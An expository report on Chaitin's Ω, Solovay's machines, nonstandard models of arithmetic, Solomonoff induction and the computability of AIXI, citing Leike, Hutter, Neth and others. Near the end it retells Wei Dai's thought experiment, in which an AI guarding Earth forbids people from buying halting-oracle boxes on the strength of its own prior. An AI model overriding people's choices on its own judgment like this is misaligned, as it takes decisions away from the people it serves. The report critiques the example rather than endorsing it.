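1. Write a program that contains p and d. It lists theorems until they have settled |p| + d different digits of Ω. It can measure the length of p for itself, so it doesn't need to store that count.
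2. Let n be the position of the furthest of these digits. Attach the other n − |p| − d of the first n digits to the end of the program as raw data.
3. The program now prints the first n digits. Its length is |p| + (n − |p| − d) bits plus some overhead, which comes to n − d plus the overhead.
4. The overhead consists of fixed instructions and a numeral for d, so it grows much more slowly than d. If d is large enough, the program has fewer than n − c bits, which is impossible.

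The theory therefore settles fewer than |p| + d digits, where d is the same for every theory. Solovay writes the bound as H(T) + C, where H(T) is the length of p and C depends only on the machine. For a machine that Chaitin programmed in LISP, C is 15,328.

Solovay says that one can compute a bound of this kind, but Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, says that one can't, because H(T), the length of the shortest program that lists the theorems of T, is uncomputable. Both statements can be defended. There is no general way to compute H(T), but any program that lists the theorems is at least that long, so its length gives a valid bound that may be larger than necessary.

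Chaitin illustrates the limit by saying that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, objects that these weights depend on how programs are encoded. He assigns the shortest code to the program that lists a theory's theorems, and the next shortest codes to any number of programs that the theory can prove halt. The theory then has the least possible complexity, yet it proves that Ω = 0.4999…, with an enormous number of nines.

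This example is consistent with the theorem because C is enormous for such a machine. But it shows that the size of the axioms alone doesn't limit the number of digits a theory can settle. The analogy with weights works better when we fix the machine before comparing theories. Settling m digits then takes at least m − C bits of axioms.

### Solovay's machine

For any 1-consistent theory T that includes PA, Solovay constructs a universal machine U such that T cannot prove the value of any digit of U's halting probability.

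Solovay starts with a universal machine V that PA can prove universal. When a program begins with 0, U ignores the 0 and runs V on the rest. U is therefore universal, since it can imitate V using programs one bit longer. Solovay uses the remaining programs, which begin with 1, to make T's theorems about digits false. U has a copy of its own text, obtained by the same trick as in Turing's proof. When it receives a program that begins with 1, it lists the theorems of T and looks for the first one that gives a digit of U's halting probability.

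Suppose the first such theorem is "the third digit is 1". The numbers between 0 and 1 whose third binary digit is 1 form four intervals of length 1/8, which start at 0.001, 0.011, 0.101 and 0.111. U reserves the three-bit programs 100, 101, 110 and 111, one for each interval. If the running total enters the interval that starts at 0.011, for example, program 101 halts, which adds 1/8 to the total and pushes it past the end of the interval. If the total later reaches the interval that starts at 0.101, program 110 halts and pushes it out again. The halting probability therefore can't lie in any of the four intervals, so its third digit is 0 and the theorem is false.

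But T is 1-consistent, so it never proves a false digit. T therefore proves no theorem of this kind, and the search never ends. This means that no program beginning with 1 halts, so U's halting probability is exactly half of V's and its first digit is 0. Calude points out that when T is ZFC, this is a true statement that ZFC cannot prove.

Anyone who accepts that T is 1-consistent can use this argument to learn the first digit. T cannot prove the digit, because it can't prove its own 1-consistency. An agent could add T's 1-consistency as a new axiom and then prove that the digit is 0. But Solovay's construction also applies to the enlarged theory, and gives another machine for which that theory can't determine any digit of Ω. For any machine fixed in advance, the new axiom raises Chaitin's bound by only a fixed amount.

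Calude extended the result to every number that is the halting probability of some universal machine. Each such number is also the halting probability of a universal machine for which ZFC can prove only the opening run of 1s in its binary expansion. For example, if the number lies between 3/4 and 7/8, its digits begin 110, and ZFC can prove only the two 1s. It can always prove those, because the running total passes 3/4 after finitely many steps and ZFC can check the calculation. To prove that the next digit is 0, it would need to prove that the number is below 7/8.

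Calude's proof assumed that the number is the halting probability of a machine that PA can prove universal. Solovay observed that this was "by no means evident", and Calude and Hay later proved it. Calude also notes that, for any finite quantity of digits, the same number is the halting probability of another machine for which ZFC can prove that many digits. Whether an agent can prove a digit therefore depends on which machine it uses to describe the number.

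### A program that halts at a nonstandard step

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. If a theory cannot prove whether a digit of Ω is 0 or 1, it has one model in which the digit is 0 and another in which it is 1.

The ordinary natural numbers form the standard model of Peano arithmetic (PA). A nonstandard model also contains elements larger than every ordinary number. The axioms cannot exclude these elements, and a program that runs forever may "halt" in such a model at a step numbered by one of them.

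In the toy machine from earlier, only the behaviour of program 111 was left open. Suppose 111 searches all proofs from the axioms of PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. PA is consistent, so 111 runs forever and the halting probability is 0.625. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that 111 runs forever. PA therefore has a model in which 111 halts at some step N.

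N can't be an ordinary number. For each ordinary number k, PA can prove that 111 has not halted by step k, by going through the calculation, and whatever PA proves is true in the model.

| | Standard model | Nonstandard model |
|---|---|---|
| Program 111 | never halts | halts at step N |
| Halting probability | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| In binary | 0.101 | 0.110 |

PA proves that the first digit is 1 but does not settle the second or third. In the nonstandard model, some element satisfies PA's formula for "a proof of a contradiction", but that element does not encode a real proof, because every real proof has finite length.

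The same reasoning applies to a universal machine. A program that really halts will halt at the same step in every model of PA, because PA proves the result of any finite computation. So no model's Ω is smaller than the true value. If a program p never really halts but halts in some model, that model's Ω is larger than the true value by at least 2^(−|p|).

No sound theory can prove "p never halts" for every program p that runs forever. *Gödel Incompleteness Revisited* gives a general argument that applies here. If one could, an agent could run p while listing the theorems and would always find out whether p halts, which Turing proved impossible. Chaitin adds that for a theory that takes N bits to specify, some program of N bits runs forever although the theory can't prove it. The theory therefore has a model in which this program halts, which makes Ω too large by at least 2^(−N). Some other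 nonstandard models agree with the standard model on every sentence of arithmetic, so they give the correct digits.

An agent can also adopt false axioms without deriving a contradiction. If it adds "program 111 halts" to PA, the resulting theory is consistent but not 1-consistent, and the agent will prove that the toy machine's halting probability is 0.75. No observation can refute this, because after any number of steps the agent can still expect the program to halt later. A black box whose answers fit a nonstandard model is similarly hard to test.

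### Two meanings of "well defined"

In one sense, a number is well defined if a theory proves that exactly one number satisfies its definition. PA and ZFC both prove this for Ω. A stronger sense requires a fact about what each digit is, whether or not anyone can prove it. Provable uniqueness doesn't establish this, because each model of the theory has exactly one Ω, but its digits can differ between models. *The Halting Probability Omega* makes the stronger claim when it describes Ω's numerical value as determined once the programming language is fixed.

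Realists about arithmetic accept the stronger claim. They take "natural number" to refer to the standard model, where every program either halts at some ordinary step or never halts. On this view, unprovable digits of Ω are like any other undiscovered facts.

Some constructivists reject numbers that nobody can calculate. In 1927 the mathematician Émile Borel imagined a number whose digits answer every yes/no question. Chaitin recounts that Borel considered this number conceivable but not really legitimate, because he believed only in numbers that someone could in principle calculate. Chaitin admits to "a sort of constructive attitude" but presents Ω as an attempt to make an uncomputable number as real as possible.

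Formalists treat mathematics as the derivation of theorems from axioms, and some of them doubt that an undecidable sentence is true or false. Such critics dismiss Ω as pure metaphysics and say that a claim about its kth digit is meaningless for large enough k. Defenders reply that set theorists study much stranger objects, so the same objection would rule out a whole branch of mathematics.

That reply won't persuade someone willing to give up the branch, but the critics face a more specific problem. A halting oracle lets us compute the first k digits of Ω from the answers to k halting questions. So anyone who holds that the kth digit has no definite value must also hold that, for some particular program, there is no fact about whether it halts.

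Formalists usually regard it as a fact that a given sentence is or isn't provable. To claim that PA is consistent is to claim that a program never halts, namely program 111 in the example. Conversely, assuming PA is 1-consistent, a program halts exactly when PA proves that it does. A formalist who accepts definite facts about what PA can prove should therefore accept that Ω has definite digits.

A sceptic can doubt both, and ask how anyone can refer to the standard model when the axioms of PA also have other models. Dedekind showed in 1888 that the natural numbers are essentially the only structure that satisfies induction for all sets of numbers. The sceptic can then ask what fixes the meaning of "all sets", since ZFC also has models whose natural numbers are nonstandard. I see no proof that would settle this, but the sceptic must then also doubt what "formula" and "proof" mean, because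 their definitions rely on the idea of a finite sequence.

Someone can accept that every digit of Ω has a definite value without accepting that every question in arithmetic has a definite answer. Raatikainen considers adding to PA, as axioms, every true statement that a particular program never halts. No program can list these axioms, but the resulting theory proves the value of every digit of Ω. It still fails to prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a true combinatorial statement about finite sets. A cautious realist could therefore accept facts about halting and remain undecided about whether harder questions have definite answers, such as whether a given program produces infinitely many outputs.

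### Decisions that depend on an unprovable digit

A computable agent can use a classical theory to prove useful facts about objects it cannot compute. For example, it can write Newton's laws in ZFC and derive the conservation of energy without calculating any orbit. Chaitin credits the computer scientists John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz with convincing him that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI system based on formal logic.

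The same approach works for some choices that involve Ω. Calude describes a machine that runs U on the rest of any program beginning with 0, and halts on the program 1. Its halting probability is ½(1 + Ω). Suppose an agent can choose between two bets with the same prize, one that a random program will halt on U and one that it will halt on this second machine. Lower bounds alone may never show which bet is better. But the agent can prove that Ω is less than 1 without knowing any of its digits, so ½(1 + Ω) is greater than Ω and the second bet is better.

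Other choices depend on a fact that the theory cannot prove. Suppose someone offers the agent one coin now if it agrees to pay 100 coins should program 111 of the toy machine, which searches for a contradiction in PA, ever halt. The program never will, so the agent should accept. An agent that accepts only if it can prove in PA that the contract is safe will search forever, or, if its search has a time limit, refuse and miss out on the coin. An agent that uses ZFC can prove that PA is consistent and will accept. But if 111 searches for a contradiction in ZFC instead, the agent that uses ZFC will also fail to find a proof.

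A digit of Ω can play the same role. With Solovay's machine for ZFC, the contract could require payment if the running total ever exceeds 1/2. If ZFC is 1-consistent, the total never exceeds 1/2, but an agent limited to ZFC cannot prove that it never does.

The agent could guess and add its guess as an axiom. If it wrongly assumes that a program never halts, running the program will eventually expose the error, though perhaps only after the agent has signed the contract. If it wrongly assumes that the program halts, it can't discover the error by running the program, however long it waits. Proof alone also can't justify treating the consistency of ZFC as a safer bet than a coin flip. For that, the agent would need probabilities over undecided sentences, such as those a logical inductor assigns.

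A fixed deadline removes the logical obstacle, because the agent can run the program until the deadline and PA can prove whatever result it finds. The calculation may still be too long to carry out, but no decision with a fixed deadline depends on an unprovable digit of Ω.

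## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: probabilities and values that can only be approximated

An agent that reasons by proof can be an ordinary program even when it reasons about the uncomputable number Ω. The agents in this section are uncomputable because their definitions use uncomputable probabilities for future observations and uncomputable values for actions. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published the underlying prediction method in 1964. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that also chooses actions.

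### The universal prior M

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a binary sequence from the bits seen so far. It starts from a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before any bits arrive. The prior comes from running a universal machine on a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, much as in the definition of Ω. Here the machine is monotone, meaning it reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time, and never erases its output. It doesn't have to halt, so a program can print an infinite sequence.

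For a finite string x, the universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal if no shorter prefix of it makes the machine print x. After seeing x, the agent predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

Short programs contribute the most to M. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and takes six. If the universal machine's language resembles Python, M gives another zero a higher probability than a one. But the switching program is shorter in the language of some other universal machine, and the M defined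 by that machine gives a one the higher probability.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that M is also a weighted mixture of all the predictors that are approximable from below. Each predictor ν has a fixed positive weight w, so M(x) is at least w times ν(x) for every string x. A theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978 relies mainly on this property, called dominance. If a computable random process generates the data, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their expected total squared error is finite, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest description of the process. The theorem doesn't cover uncomputable observations, such as the digits of Ω.

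### Programs that stop printing

With ordinary probabilities, the chance that a sequence begins with x equals the chance that it begins with x0 plus the chance that it begins with x1. M does not have this property. A second toy machine with four programs shows why.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0000… |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0111… |
| 110 | 0.125 | 0, then nothing more |
| 111 | 0.125 | 1111… |

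Three programs print a 0 first, so M(0) is 0.875. But M(00) is 0.5 and M(01) is 0.25, which add up to only 0.75. The missing 0.125 is the weight of program 110, which prints a 0 and then runs forever without printing anything else.

On a universal machine, every string x has programs that print x and then nothing more. The difference M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) is the probability that the machine's entire output is x. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it the semimeasure loss, because a function with such shortfalls is a semimeasure rather than a measure, whose probabilities add up.

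The shortfall is a kind of non-halting probability. To count program 110 towards it, an observer must know that 110 will never print another bit, and running the program can refute this but cannot confirm it. An estimate of the shortfall rises when a program finishes printing x and falls when one of those programs prints a further bit, so it behaves like the difference between two halting probabilities. Solomonoff could not have avoided the problem by leaving such programs out because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can determine which programs define predictors without a shortfall.

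### Rising bounds and unsteady predictions

M(x) can be approximated from below in the same way as Ω, except that the running total includes a minimal program's weight once that program has printed x, even if it never halts. The agent's predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such numbers.

Suppose that after an hour of computing, the lower bound for M(x0) is 0.30 and the lower bound for M(x1) is 0.10. Every program found so far that prints x has also printed a further bit, so the lower bound for M(x) is 0.40. The agent estimates the probability of a 0 as 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. During the next hour it finds more programs that print x1, which raises the bound for M(x1) to 0.30 and the bound for M(x) to 0.60, so the estimate drops to 0.5. If it then finds programs with a total weight of 0.15 that print x and nothing more, the bound for M(x) rises to 0.75 and the estimate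 drops to 0.4. The estimate fell even though no bound decreased, and finding more programs that print x0 could raise it again.

The estimates do converge, since M(x) is never 0, so the predictions are limit computable. Leike and Hutter give a proof by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that they are not approximable from below:

1. Suppose that they were. Someone could then build a sequence in stages. At each stage, search through ways of continuing the sequence until the rising estimates confirm that, after one of them, M gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 0. Write that continuation, followed by a 1.
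2. The search always succeeds, because after enough added zeros M becomes confident of another zero.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, so M must eventually become almost certain of each next bit. But at the end of every stage the next bit is a 1 to which M gives a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

A similar argument shows that M itself is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use a sequence in which M gives each bit a probability below 0.6, given the bits before it. If M were computable, a program could write this sequence by refining its estimates at each step until it found such a bit. One always exists because the probabilities of the two possible bits add up to at most 1. M would then give the first t bits a probability below 0.6^t, which shrinks towards 0 as t grows. But the sequence would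 be computable, and dominance keeps M above a fixed positive number along any computable sequence.

### AIXI

AIXI applies the same idea to an agent that acts. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a mixture, written ξ, of all environments that are approximable from below:

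ξ = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν over all such environments ν,

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. This is M for sequences that respond to what the agent does.

A policy is a rule that selects an action after every history. Its value is the expected total of its discounted rewards under ξ. The reward at step t is multiplied by a discount γ(t), and the discounts have a finite sum, so the total is finite even if the agent never stops. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value. Calculating its next action would require averaging over all the percepts that might follow each action, assuming the best action after each percept, and continuing without end.

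Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total. The value of an action is therefore a ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below, so it is limit computable, like M's predictions. AIXI must still compare these values to find the largest.

### Actions of equal value

Comparing values can be hard even if the agent knows its environment and can calculate each value to any accuracy. Suppose the agent must choose once between two investments. Investment β pays half a coin every day. Investment α does too, unless a certain program P halts. If P halts at step n, α pays a whole coin on day n if P returns true and nothing that day if P returns false.

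An agent that always makes the best choice must take α if P returns true and β if P returns false. If P never halts, the investments are equally good and it may take either. Its choices would therefore form an arbitration oracle, which no program can compute. Being free to take either action in a tie doesn't help, because the agent can't tell when there is a tie.

Leike and Hutter define an exactly optimal policy by breaking ties between actions in a fixed order of preference. To follow this policy, an agent must know whether two actions have equal value. If it can only approximate the values, it will eventually detect any difference, but it can never confirm that they are equal. Finding the exact optimum is therefore one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than approximating the values.

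An agent that accepts a small loss avoids the problem. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value. Such an agent estimates the value of each action accurately enough for the chosen ε and takes the one with the highest estimate. It doesn't need to determine whether the top two are exactly equal, since either is good enough. Suppose the agent in the example weights the first day's payment by 1/2, the second day's by 1/4, and so on. It runs P for ten steps. If P has not halted by then, the investments differ in value by less than 0.0003, and an agent with an ε of 0.001 can take either one.

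The loss need not be permanent. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, an earlier paper on AIXI alone, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that ε can shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate. The agent's value then converges to the optimum, and the policy is no harder to compute than with a fixed ε.

### How uncomputable M and AIXI are

The table restates the three papers' main results in this report's terms. The upper bound is a kind of device or approximation that suffices, and the lower bound is one that does not.

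| Quantity | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | approximable from below | not computable |
| M's predictions | limit computable | not approximable from below or above |
| M, normalised | limit computable | not approximable from below or above |
| M without programs whose output is finite | approximable from above with a halting oracle | not limit computable* |
| The same, normalised | limit computable with a halting oracle | not approximable from below or above with a halting oracle* |
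| AIXI, exactly optimal | limit computable with a halting oracle | not computable; as hard as the halting problem* |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | limit computable | as hard as the halting problem* |

\* Proved only for some universal machines, and for ε-optimal AIXI also only for some ε.

Normalising M means rescaling its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The fourth row instead avoids the shortfall by leaving out every program that eventually stops printing. This is much harder, because it requires knowing which programs print infinitely many bits. That question has the same form as whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers, so even a halting oracle can't always answer it.

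To prove that AIXI is uncomputable, Leike and Hutter define an environment using AIXI's policy. The reward is 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. The mixture ξ would still give this environment some weight, so deviating would have a fixed positive expected reward. AIXI would then prefer to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

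The lower bound for ε-optimal AIXI depends on the missing probability. In the proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and the other gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain program halts. If the program doesn't halt, the second action leads the environment to eventually stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that gives this environment enough weight that the two actions always differ in value by at least 1/8. An agent with an ε of 1/9 must therefore choose the better action, which shows whether the program halts. In a known environment that always continues, by contrast, an ε-optimal policy is computable if the discounts are, because the agent can ignore everything after the point where the remaining discounts are negligible.

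According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, AIXI is not limit computable, which is a stronger claim than the lower bound in the table. A problem as hard as the halting problem can still be limit computable, since a program can guess that another program runs forever and change its guess if that program halts. Leike and Hutter prove the stronger result for an optimal agent in one specially constructed environment, not for AIXI itself. They also prove the abstract's claim, for some universal machines, under AIXI's original definition, which treats the missing probability differently.

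### What the missing probability means

Hutter's original definition calculates the total reward up to step m, weights it by the probability that the environment is still running at step m, and lets m grow. In the limit, only histories that continue forever count. Leike and Hutter give a simple case in which this goes wrong. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. The definition used earlier in this section, known as the recursive value function, counts every reward when the agent receives it, so the agent chooses the first. Leike and Hutter adopt it mainly because its values are easier to approximate, and they take no position on whether environments really can end.

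A designer can interpret the missing probability in three main ways: normalise it away, treat it as the chance that the agent dies, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next. These readings lead to different predictions and choices. For the predictions, suppose that M(x) is exactly 0.75 and that M(x0) and M(x1) are both 0.30, so 0.15 is missing. For the choices, Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 each time. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before giving the reward. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values for the death reading, and the others follow from their definitions.

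| Reading | Probability that the next bit is 0 | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Death | 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 4/3 |

A normalising agent ignores the possibility that the environment ends, so it takes the risk. Standard arguments about rational belief give normalisation some support. As Neth explains, an agent whose probabilities don't sum to one will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Normalisation also helps agents that seek information instead of reward. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent wants to be uncertain about its next percept, measured by entropy, so that it learns something from observing it. One action would reveal which of two environments the agent is in, but produces a percept only one time in ten. The other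 action produces a percept half the time, but it is the same percept in both environments. Without normalisation, the first action scores 0.432 and the second 0.5, so the agent selects the action from which it learns nothing.

Once M is normalised, it can no longer be approximated from below. There are also several ways to normalise it. Solomonoff's method preserves the ratio between M(x0) and M(x1), but Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. Another approach, which belongs with reflective oracles, is to use an oracle that can complete M consistently.

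If the missing probability is read as a chance of death, the agent expects the sequence to end after x with probability 0.2, the missing 0.15 divided by 0.75. Wyeth and Hutter credit Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) with showing that this is equivalent to moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If an environment is certain to continue, subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But if it might end, the subtraction can make every reward negative while the reward after death stays 0, and an agent that expects only negative rewards will try to end the environment as soon as it can. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It comes from programs that stop printing, which may happen for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival.

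Wyeth and Hutter's own proposal is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent has a set of probability distributions (a credal set) containing every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the missing 0.15 might belong to x0, so the probability of a 0 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent chooses actions by evaluating each policy under the distribution that gives that policy the lowest value. This value is a Choquet integral. In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever, and taking the risk has a value of 4/3. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, and the value falls to 2/3, as in the death reading. The recursive value function is therefore a special case of the Choquet integral, provided that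 rewards are never negative and can be 0.

This approach also works for goals other than collecting rewards. Wyeth and Hutter let the agent assign a utility to each whole history. They require the utility to be continuous, meaning that events in the distant future make little difference. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more step. If the utility is continuous, nonnegative and approximable from below, then the best achievable worst-case value is also approximable from below. On the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative.

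The improvement is smaller than it looks, because once the agent has seen some data it needs conditional probabilities, which often can't be approximated from below. Wyeth and Hutter also say that their result doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's approximation to AIXI, which requires only that values be limit computable. They admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a philosophically justified normalisation might still be found. Easier computation is a reason to prefer one definition when the candidates are otherwise equal, but in the perilous environment the readings prescribe different actions.

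### Should an ideal agent be limit computable?

Nobody can build AIXI, so it can only serve as an ideal for agents that people can build. Leike and Hutter argue that such ideals are "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice", and conclude that an ideal agent must be limit computable, which is the highest level of computability that an ordinary computer can approach. A limit computable policy has an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it and the right answer if it runs long enough.

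ε-optimal AIXI meets this standard, but it doesn't explore enough to overcome a misleading prior. Leike and Hutter therefore also construct a limit computable agent, based on one called BayesExp, that sets aside periods for exploration. In any computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 if the discounts meet a certain condition.

Limit computability is a weak guarantee for an agent with a deadline, because the agent has no way to tell when the answer has settled. At the deadline, it must act on its current guess, and the definition does not limit how bad that guess may be. Limit computability is more convincing as a minimum requirement, which rules out ideals that no amount of computing would approach, than as evidence that a particular approximation is good.

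### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that approximation also conflicts with one of the main defences of Solomonoff's method. Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run. The priors of any two universal machines dominate each other, so they assign probability 0 to the same events, and a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. (Neth states this for normalised priors.) Critics also object that M is uncomputable, and defenders reply that computers can approximate it. According to Neth, the two replies conflict because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

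The argument starts from a result that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior whose probabilities sum to 1, there is a computable sequence of bits that always does the opposite of what the prior predicts. The prior gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability 0. Another computable prior may give the same sequence a positive probability.

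Neth's example of such a pair starts with a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. If ties go to 0, its opposite sequence is all zeros. The second prior gives probability 1/2 to the sequence of all zeros and otherwise expects fair coin flips. After ten zeros, the second prior gives another zero a probability of about 0.9995, while the first still gives it 0.5. If the zeros continue, the two priors will disagree forever. Neth also cites a more general 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

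This doesn't contradict Leike and Hutter's results, because the two arguments concern different limits. If the data stay fixed and computing time grows, every limit computation of M's prediction approaches the same number. Neth considers an agent that keeps receiving data and has to predict each bit after a finite amount of computing. The agent can spend more time on each successive bit, but any computable schedule makes the whole procedure a single computable predictor, so Putnam's construction applies to it.

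One reply is to accept only approximations that agree on which sequences have probability 0. Neth objects that these approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, while the appeal of M is that it can learn any computable pattern. This limitation may be acceptable in practice. A designer could, for example, use a mixture of all programs that print their nth bit within n² steps. This mixture is computable, and any two priors that give every such program a positive weight will converge if one of those programs generates the data. The designer would have no guarantee for sequences that take longer to compute.

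Another reply is that M remains the agent's real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating it, so it doesn't matter if they disagree. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Whether it can depends on what makes it true that an agent has a particular prior, which Neth leaves open. If a prior is whatever explains the agent's actual bets and predictions, the reply fails, because a computable approximation already explains them.

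Solomonoff regarded M as a "gold standard" for other methods, a role it can play without anyone adopting it. Neth accepts that an ideal can be valuable even if nobody can implement it, but points out that no computable approximation shares the long-run behaviour that made M attractive. Finally, one can give up the search for an objective prior. Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior expresses an agent's own assumptions about the world, so they have no reason to expect that two agents with different assumptions will always converge, and Neth's argument raises no new problem for them.

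Neth's argument has a gap because it treats the method of approximation as a black box and assumes only that the method produces a computable prior. The argument does show that convergence isn't guaranteed, but a prior that expects fair coin flips forever is hardly a serious attempt to approximate M. The theorem doesn't establish whether two reasonable approximations, built from the same universal machine with different time limits, would disagree on data that an agent is likely to meet.

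## Predicting uncomputable data: the black box, the sheet of digits and the Berry argument

Solomonoff's theorem about the universal prior M doesn't cover data that no program can generate, such as the digits of Ω or the answers of a halting oracle. How well M predicts such data depends on how we score the predictions and on what else the agent has observed.

### The aliens' black box

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens contact Earth and claim that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that work as halting oracles and answer one question an hour, and provide a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no fault with it. Many people want to buy a box, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It reasons with a universal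 prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has been right every time by chance.

Dai's moral is that a universal prior leaves out part of what people mean by induction, because people could come to believe in the box. (Whether any finite series of tests should convince them is a separate question.)

"Probability zero" here refers to the infinite list of correct answers, since M gives a positive probability to every finite list. Every other uncomputable sequence also has probability zero. If M's probabilities for longer and longer beginnings of a sequence fell towards a positive limit L, someone could compute the sequence. They would start from a beginning whose probability is below 1.5L and run programs until the lower bound on the probability of some longer continuation exceeds 0.75L. The correct continuation has probability at least L, so a conflicting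 one can't also exceed 0.75L, because together they would have more than 1.5L. The continuation found must therefore belong to the sequence, and the same search finds as many further bits as anyone wants.

### Competing with every computable predictor

Dai returned to the problem in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), a mailing-list discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, replied that M is meant as a competitor to every computable way of assigning probabilities, not as an assumption that the universe is computable. People presumably reason about uncomputable objects by computable means, so their way of reasoning is one of the predictors in M's mixture.

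Dominance makes this reply precise. After each bit, we add to a predictor's score the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit, which is 0 if the predictor was certain and right, and −1 if it gave the bit a probability of 50 per cent. Let ν be a computable predictor with weight w in M, and let x be the data so far.

1. Multiplying the probabilities that ν gave to the successive bits produces ν(x), its probability for the whole string. Its total score is therefore log ν(x).
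2. In the same way, M's total score is at least log M(x). Normalising M can only raise it.
3. By dominance, M(x) is at least w times ν(x). So M's score is at least log ν(x) − log(1/w).

M's total log loss therefore exceeds ν's by at most log(1/w), however long the data continue. If ν has a weight of 2^(−100), for example, the difference is at most 100 bits. The proof makes no assumption about where x came from.

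In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves the bound for mixtures in general and distinguishes two senses in which a predictor might be universal. A reliable predictor converges to the truth whenever the data have a computable source, and an optimal one does about as well as any computable method on any data. Optimality doesn't require nature to be computable. But Sterkenburg points out that M's predictions are themselves uncomputable, so anyone who thinks that only computable methods are possible has to exclude M. Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of reasoning agents, noted in the 2009 discussion that other uncomputable priors dominate M, so the bound alone doesn't show that M is the one to use.

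The bound also means that the story about the box needs correcting. An agent that uses M would learn to expect correct answers from the box, even though it has no hypothesis on which the box is always right. Suppose the scientists ask whether each of the first million programs halts, in order, and the box always answers correctly. A program that contains the number of them that halt can compute the whole list of answers, using the counting trick described earlier. That number takes 20 bits, so M gives the correct list a probability of at least 2^(−20−c), where c is a fixed overhead. Each time M gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the list so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 + c times in a million questions.

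The agent can also learn to use the box. Trusting the box's answers and using them to predict other events is a computable rule, given the record of those answers, so M's mixture includes it. Dai asked about a person who augments himself with uncomputable hardware and starts "thinking uncomputable thoughts". The bound covers him only if the agent also receives the hardware's output as input, because otherwise he has information that the agent lacks.

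### Three prediction games

Whether M "beats" a computable player depends on the game.

| Game | Rules | How far M can fall behind a player of weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | State a probability for the next bit and add its log score | log(1/w) bits |
| Bounded betting | Start with one coin and bet any part of your money at even odds; never go below zero | ends with at least w times the other player's money |
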